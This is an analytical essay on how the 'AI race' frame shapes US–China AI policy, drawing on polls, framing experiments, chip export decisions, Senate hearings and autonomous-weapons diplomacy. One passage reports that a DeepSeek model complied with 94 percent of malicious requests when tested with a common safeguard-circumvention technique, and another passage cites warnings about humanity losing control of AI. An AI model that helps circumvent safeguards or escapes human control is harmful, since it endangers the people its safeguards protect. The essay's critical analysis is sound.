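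Schiff and Schiff's article for a London School of Economics blog cites the growing competition between the United States and China as one example of a story, and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, as another. The researchers recorded whether anyone at an office clicked on the linked material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

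Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective because the difference is small. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, 134 of every 1,000 would have responded to a story. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the gain may be due to a story or fact sheet being more inviting than a home page.

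The competition and ethics frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. An advocate who wants a legislator's attention therefore doesn't seem to need the competition frame. But they sent six versions of the email, which matches three kinds of content with two frames each, so every email apparently carried one frame or the other. Without an unframed version for comparison, which Zhang and Dafoe's prompt also lacked, we can't tell whether both frames were effective or both were useless.

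Clicks also measure attention, not opinion. The emails could draw the same number of clicks and still lead to very different bills, since a legislator who reads about China may propose money for research, while one who reads about Williams may propose limits on police software. Clicks don't show whether the legislator or an assistant opened the link, either. The experiment is good evidence about agenda-setting, the process by which some issues gain policymakers' attention, but it did not measure votes or legislation.

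### Opinion polls and the "barometer"

Researchers could test CSET's "barometer" assumption directly by asking people the same question every year and comparing the answers with the amount of race language in that year's news. CSET's counts end in 2020, and the recent polls on American leadership in AI are single surveys with different questions, so the polls can't establish whether the barometer was accurate. They do show that public opinion is hard to reduce to a single measure.

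In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Support looked much higher in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), where 72 percent rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10. Yet most voters in a Change Research poll would choose stricter rules even if that could give China the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). An even larger majority supported safety rules in a Gallup survey, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

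The wording of the questions explains much of this. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives Pew's wording, but Swartz summarizes the Change Research question without quoting it.

| Survey | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important, if at all, it is for the U.S. to be "the world's leader" in developing AI | Extremely 22%, very 21%, somewhat 34%, not too 13%, not at all 9% |
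| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI development and use, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) | 10: 37%; 6 or higher: 72% |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter AI rules, even if this might cede the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
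| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | Whether to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, speed 9% |

Pew's and RAND's figures differ largely because the two surveys counted support differently. RAND's 72 percent includes people who chose 6 or 7, only a little above the middle of the scale. Many of them might have answered "somewhat important" to Pew, and counting that answer as support raises Pew's figure to 77 percent. The share giving the highest answer still differs, at 37 percent for RAND and 22 percent for Pew. But the surveys were a year apart and used different scales, so this isn't good evidence that enthusiasm for American leadership fell.

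RAND went beyond what it had asked when it described its result as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. Someone can consider leadership very important without putting it above everything else, and neither RAND nor Pew mentioned a trade-off. A voter who rates American leadership 9 out of 10 and safety 10 out of 10 would count as a strong supporter of leadership in RAND's survey and still choose stricter rules in Change Research's survey. An earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, found majorities for both stricter rules and keeping the American lead, much as Zhang and Dafoe's participants had agreed with both of their statements.

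The alternative offered can also change an answer considerably. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution in AI development, asked about a ban on local data centers. When the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban, compared with 38 percent who chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. A poll that offers only "regulate" or "fall behind" may likewise get a different answer from one that includes a way to regulate without falling behind.

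Naming China in a poll question may also affect the answers. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling project, concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can weaken support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. Gallup found 80 percent support for rules with a question that asked people to weigh safety against speed and did not name China. Comparing that result with Change Research's can't isolate the effect of naming China, because the samples and the rest of the wording also differed. A pollster could isolate it by asking everyone Gallup's question and adding a sentence about China for a randomly chosen half.

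People can also accept that there is an AI race and still favor restraint. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage in the race to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Both options assumed a race, so counting race language would not distinguish between their supporters.

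Public opinion is also divided. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The figure was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, about cutting red tape to help American companies "win". Of those voters, 35 percent agreed, 21 percent disagreed, and 44 percent did neither.

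Many Americans also believe that the United States is behind China in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe found a milder version of this belief in an earlier survey, where 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46 percent said the same of American research. They suggested that media stories about China catching up might be responsible, but neither survey tested that explanation.

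## The frames in policy arguments since 2021

Since 2021, American officials and companies have used the race frame to argue both for blocking chip sales to China and for expanding them, and both for new government programs and for fewer rules. This history shows that policy can change a lot while the language stays the same, but not what officials and companies would have done if nobody had described AI as a race.

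### One frame, opposite policies

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission wanted more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It got only part of this. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the Pentagon's request for AI money slightly more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

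In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. Former CSET staff helped design these controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the main work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Their role need not conflict with the earlier warning in CSET's "Mainframes" that arms-race dynamics could hinder cooperation, since someone can believe that the rivalry is real and still find race language careless. They influenced policy by taking government jobs, so their influence is not evidence that news coverage of a race affected policy.

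By 2024, opponents of regulation were making the race argument too. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules said that the United States would lose the arms race without it. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

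The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and the first line says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan proposes removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules, but also speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense.

Around the same time, the administration angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later authorized exports of another Nvidia chip, the H200. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets that decision as a new way of signalling power. David Sacks, the White House adviser, defended chip sales in the language of the race. He said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's."

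These policies conflict because each one depends on a further assumption as well as on the race frame:

| Further assumption | Policy | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| China can't soon replace the American chips it loses | Restrict chip sales | Biden administration, Anthropic |
| China will build its own chips if it can't buy American ones | Allow chip sales | Sacks, Nvidia |
| Rules slow American companies down | Remove or block rules | Cruz, opponents of SB 1047 |
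| Well-designed rules help American companies lead | Regulate carefully | Senate Democrats |
| Private companies won't do enough without public money | Fund government programs | National Security Commission on AI |

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took the fourth position when he presented his plan for AI legislation in 2023. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI.

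A frame does not determine policy by itself. Chip policy reversed between 2022 and 2025 even though the frame stayed the same. The government changed, and so did its beliefs about chips and the companies closest to it.

The weaker claim that the frame limits the choices people consider is still plausible. Every policy in the table aims at an American lead, and none involves both countries slowing down together. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The failed ban on state rules shows that this is an exaggeration.

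### Persuasion, interests and events

Language about an AI race and policy might appear together because the language persuaded officials. Companies and officials might also have used it to promote policies they already wanted, or events in China might have led to both the language and the policy.

Companies' interests could easily explain their policy arguments. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. Nvidia, which sells chips, opposes chip controls, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supports them. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wanted billions in government funding, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One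 official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch."

Still, a company can sincerely believe an argument that it profits from, so a match between position and interest is weak evidence of motive. Cases of companies using the race argument against their own interests would be more informative.

Events also mattered. American worries grew after China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. But officials sometimes cite an event to justify a decision they have already made. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so R1 can hardly have caused the decision, but David Sacks then cited it as proof that Trump had been right.

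Persuasion is the hardest of the three to establish. According to Transformer, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The first chip controls came a month earlier, so the idea explains their later expansion better than their origin. Stronger evidence would be memos or drafts showing that an official changed position after hearing the argument.

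### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Public hearings offer a partial substitute, because they record what witnesses told legislators and how legislators replied. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into broad themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls this last belief "AI nationalism".

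Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules that targeted particular uses of AI without hindering innovation, and Altman wanted to protect small companies and researchers. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead". Among the senators, Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Amy Klobuchar spoke of an American way of doing things, and Richard Blumenthal described AI as a form of expression.

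Leach concludes that senators took these ideas up after industry had laid them out. The order of the hearings doesn't support this very well. Coons spoke at the first hearing, Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Altman and Montgomery did testify at the first, but the remarks Leach quotes from them don't mention China. Coons could easily have had his concern before the hearings began.

AI nationalism is also much broader than the race frame, since it covers free expression and small business. Leach gives examples of AI nationalism rather than counts, so it is unclear how often anyone voiced it. The industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain too, because Leach puts it at ten of sixteen but elsewhere gives a total of 21, which would make it slightly under half.

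### The argument of "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Most critics of the race frame argue that it is false or dangerous. Abiri, a law professor, instead accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He opposes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, a policy based on the view that the national security benefit of each month of extra speed outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce. Abiri rejects all three assumptions on which this view depends.

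One claim is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a small gap in test scores may represent several months of development, and a short lead can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Attackers who had such a model first could have exploited such bugs. Abiri argues more convincingly that a temporary lead is a poor reason to give up oversight permanently, though legislators can restore rules they have removed.

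The Regulation Sacrifice also assumes that rules seriously slow innovation. Much of the research that Abiri cites against this concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness and some added innovation in cleaner technologies. This research supports the view that rules need not do much harm, but it is weaker evidence for his stronger claim that rules often speed up innovation, because environmental rules encourage the clean technology they require. The equivalent for AI would be better safety methods, which may or may not make models more capable.

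The final assumption is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects such racing to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. But American rules don't bind Chinese developers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If anyone can download the less guarded model, American safeguards remove only part of the danger.

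Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI. He acknowledges that the evidence about motives there is more circumstantial. China also kept its security assessments and strict content rules, so American companies' Chinese competitors are still regulated.

### Whether the race exists

In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave conceded that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three co-authors argue that American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China to advance their own policies. One co-author based the Transformer article largely on that research and described the paper as forthcoming. The paper has since appeared as a preprint dated 28 April 2026. *Superintelligence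 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as unpublished.

The evidence for the fiction comes mainly from Chinese plans and spending. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

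Public plans are limited evidence of what a secretive government intends, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. The spending gap is also hard to interpret, because American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies could buy with more money. Low spending may reflect those restrictions as much as a lack of ambition.

In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) considers the struggle for leadership in AI and innovation the defining geopolitical contest of the century. He recommends using export controls strategically and adopting AI without "undue regulation". As evidence, he cites a 2024 speech in which Xi Jinping told scientists to fight on the "main battlefield of international competition". Xi was talking about innovation in general, so the speech shows that China sees a technological rivalry, but not that it is racing to build AGI.

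Williams expects AI to become an ordinary technology like electricity, much as Chinese planners do. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. Both positions are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that a race to a single decisive prize is fictional. Much of the dispute over whether a race exists comes from people using the word to mean different things.

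The disagreement about what to do is more substantial. Anthropic argues that close competition would press companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Abiri fears much the same thing, but Anthropic's remedy is to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Rendall and his co-authors reply that pursuing such a lead could provoke the race Anthropic wants to avoid, since they don't think China is yet committed to one. They warn that the United States could lose such a race, and that the race could lead to war or to humanity losing control of AI.

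Nobody has tested either prediction. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the time to be careful. American companies also race one another, as Kyle Chan observes in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Even with a two-year US lead over China, OpenAI would still face pressure from Google.

Chan thinks the race frame oversimplifies the relationship. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, makes the same argument and challenges the idea of a zero-sum contest. On the same Brookings program, former Obama adviser David Edelman partly agreed. He thinks the race is mostly a "rationalization of policy" in the United States but is more deeply built into politics and economics in China. If he is right, American companies may have exaggerated a race that Beijing takes quite seriously.

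### Diplomacy in 2026

Race language has continued even as the United States and China have explored talks. In May 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. In remarks that Brookings played in June, Bessent said he wanted to keep the American lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Rendall and colleagues, citing a September news report, quote Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

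Chinese leaders have also combined the two themes. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Officials who talk of winning may still negotiate, as American and Soviet leaders did over nuclear weapons, but hostile language may make talks harder. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the American Action Plan undercut people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

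The Killer Robots frame had faded from the news by 2020, but governments kept discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons.

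The convention's review conference produced much less than supporters wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Russia blocked them, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed the United States as well as Russia, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

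Decision-making rules explain this result better than the amount of news coverage does. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. In the General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority but aren't binding, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

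CSET's counts stop in 2020, so they can't show whether the Killer Robots frame later recovered. Governments remained interested in the issue despite the frame's decline. The experts had a mandate and a schedule of meetings that did not depend on newspapers, and the use of armed drones in Ukraine and elsewhere gave diplomats new reasons to act. Russia's position would have been more useful for predicting the outcome than any count of articles.
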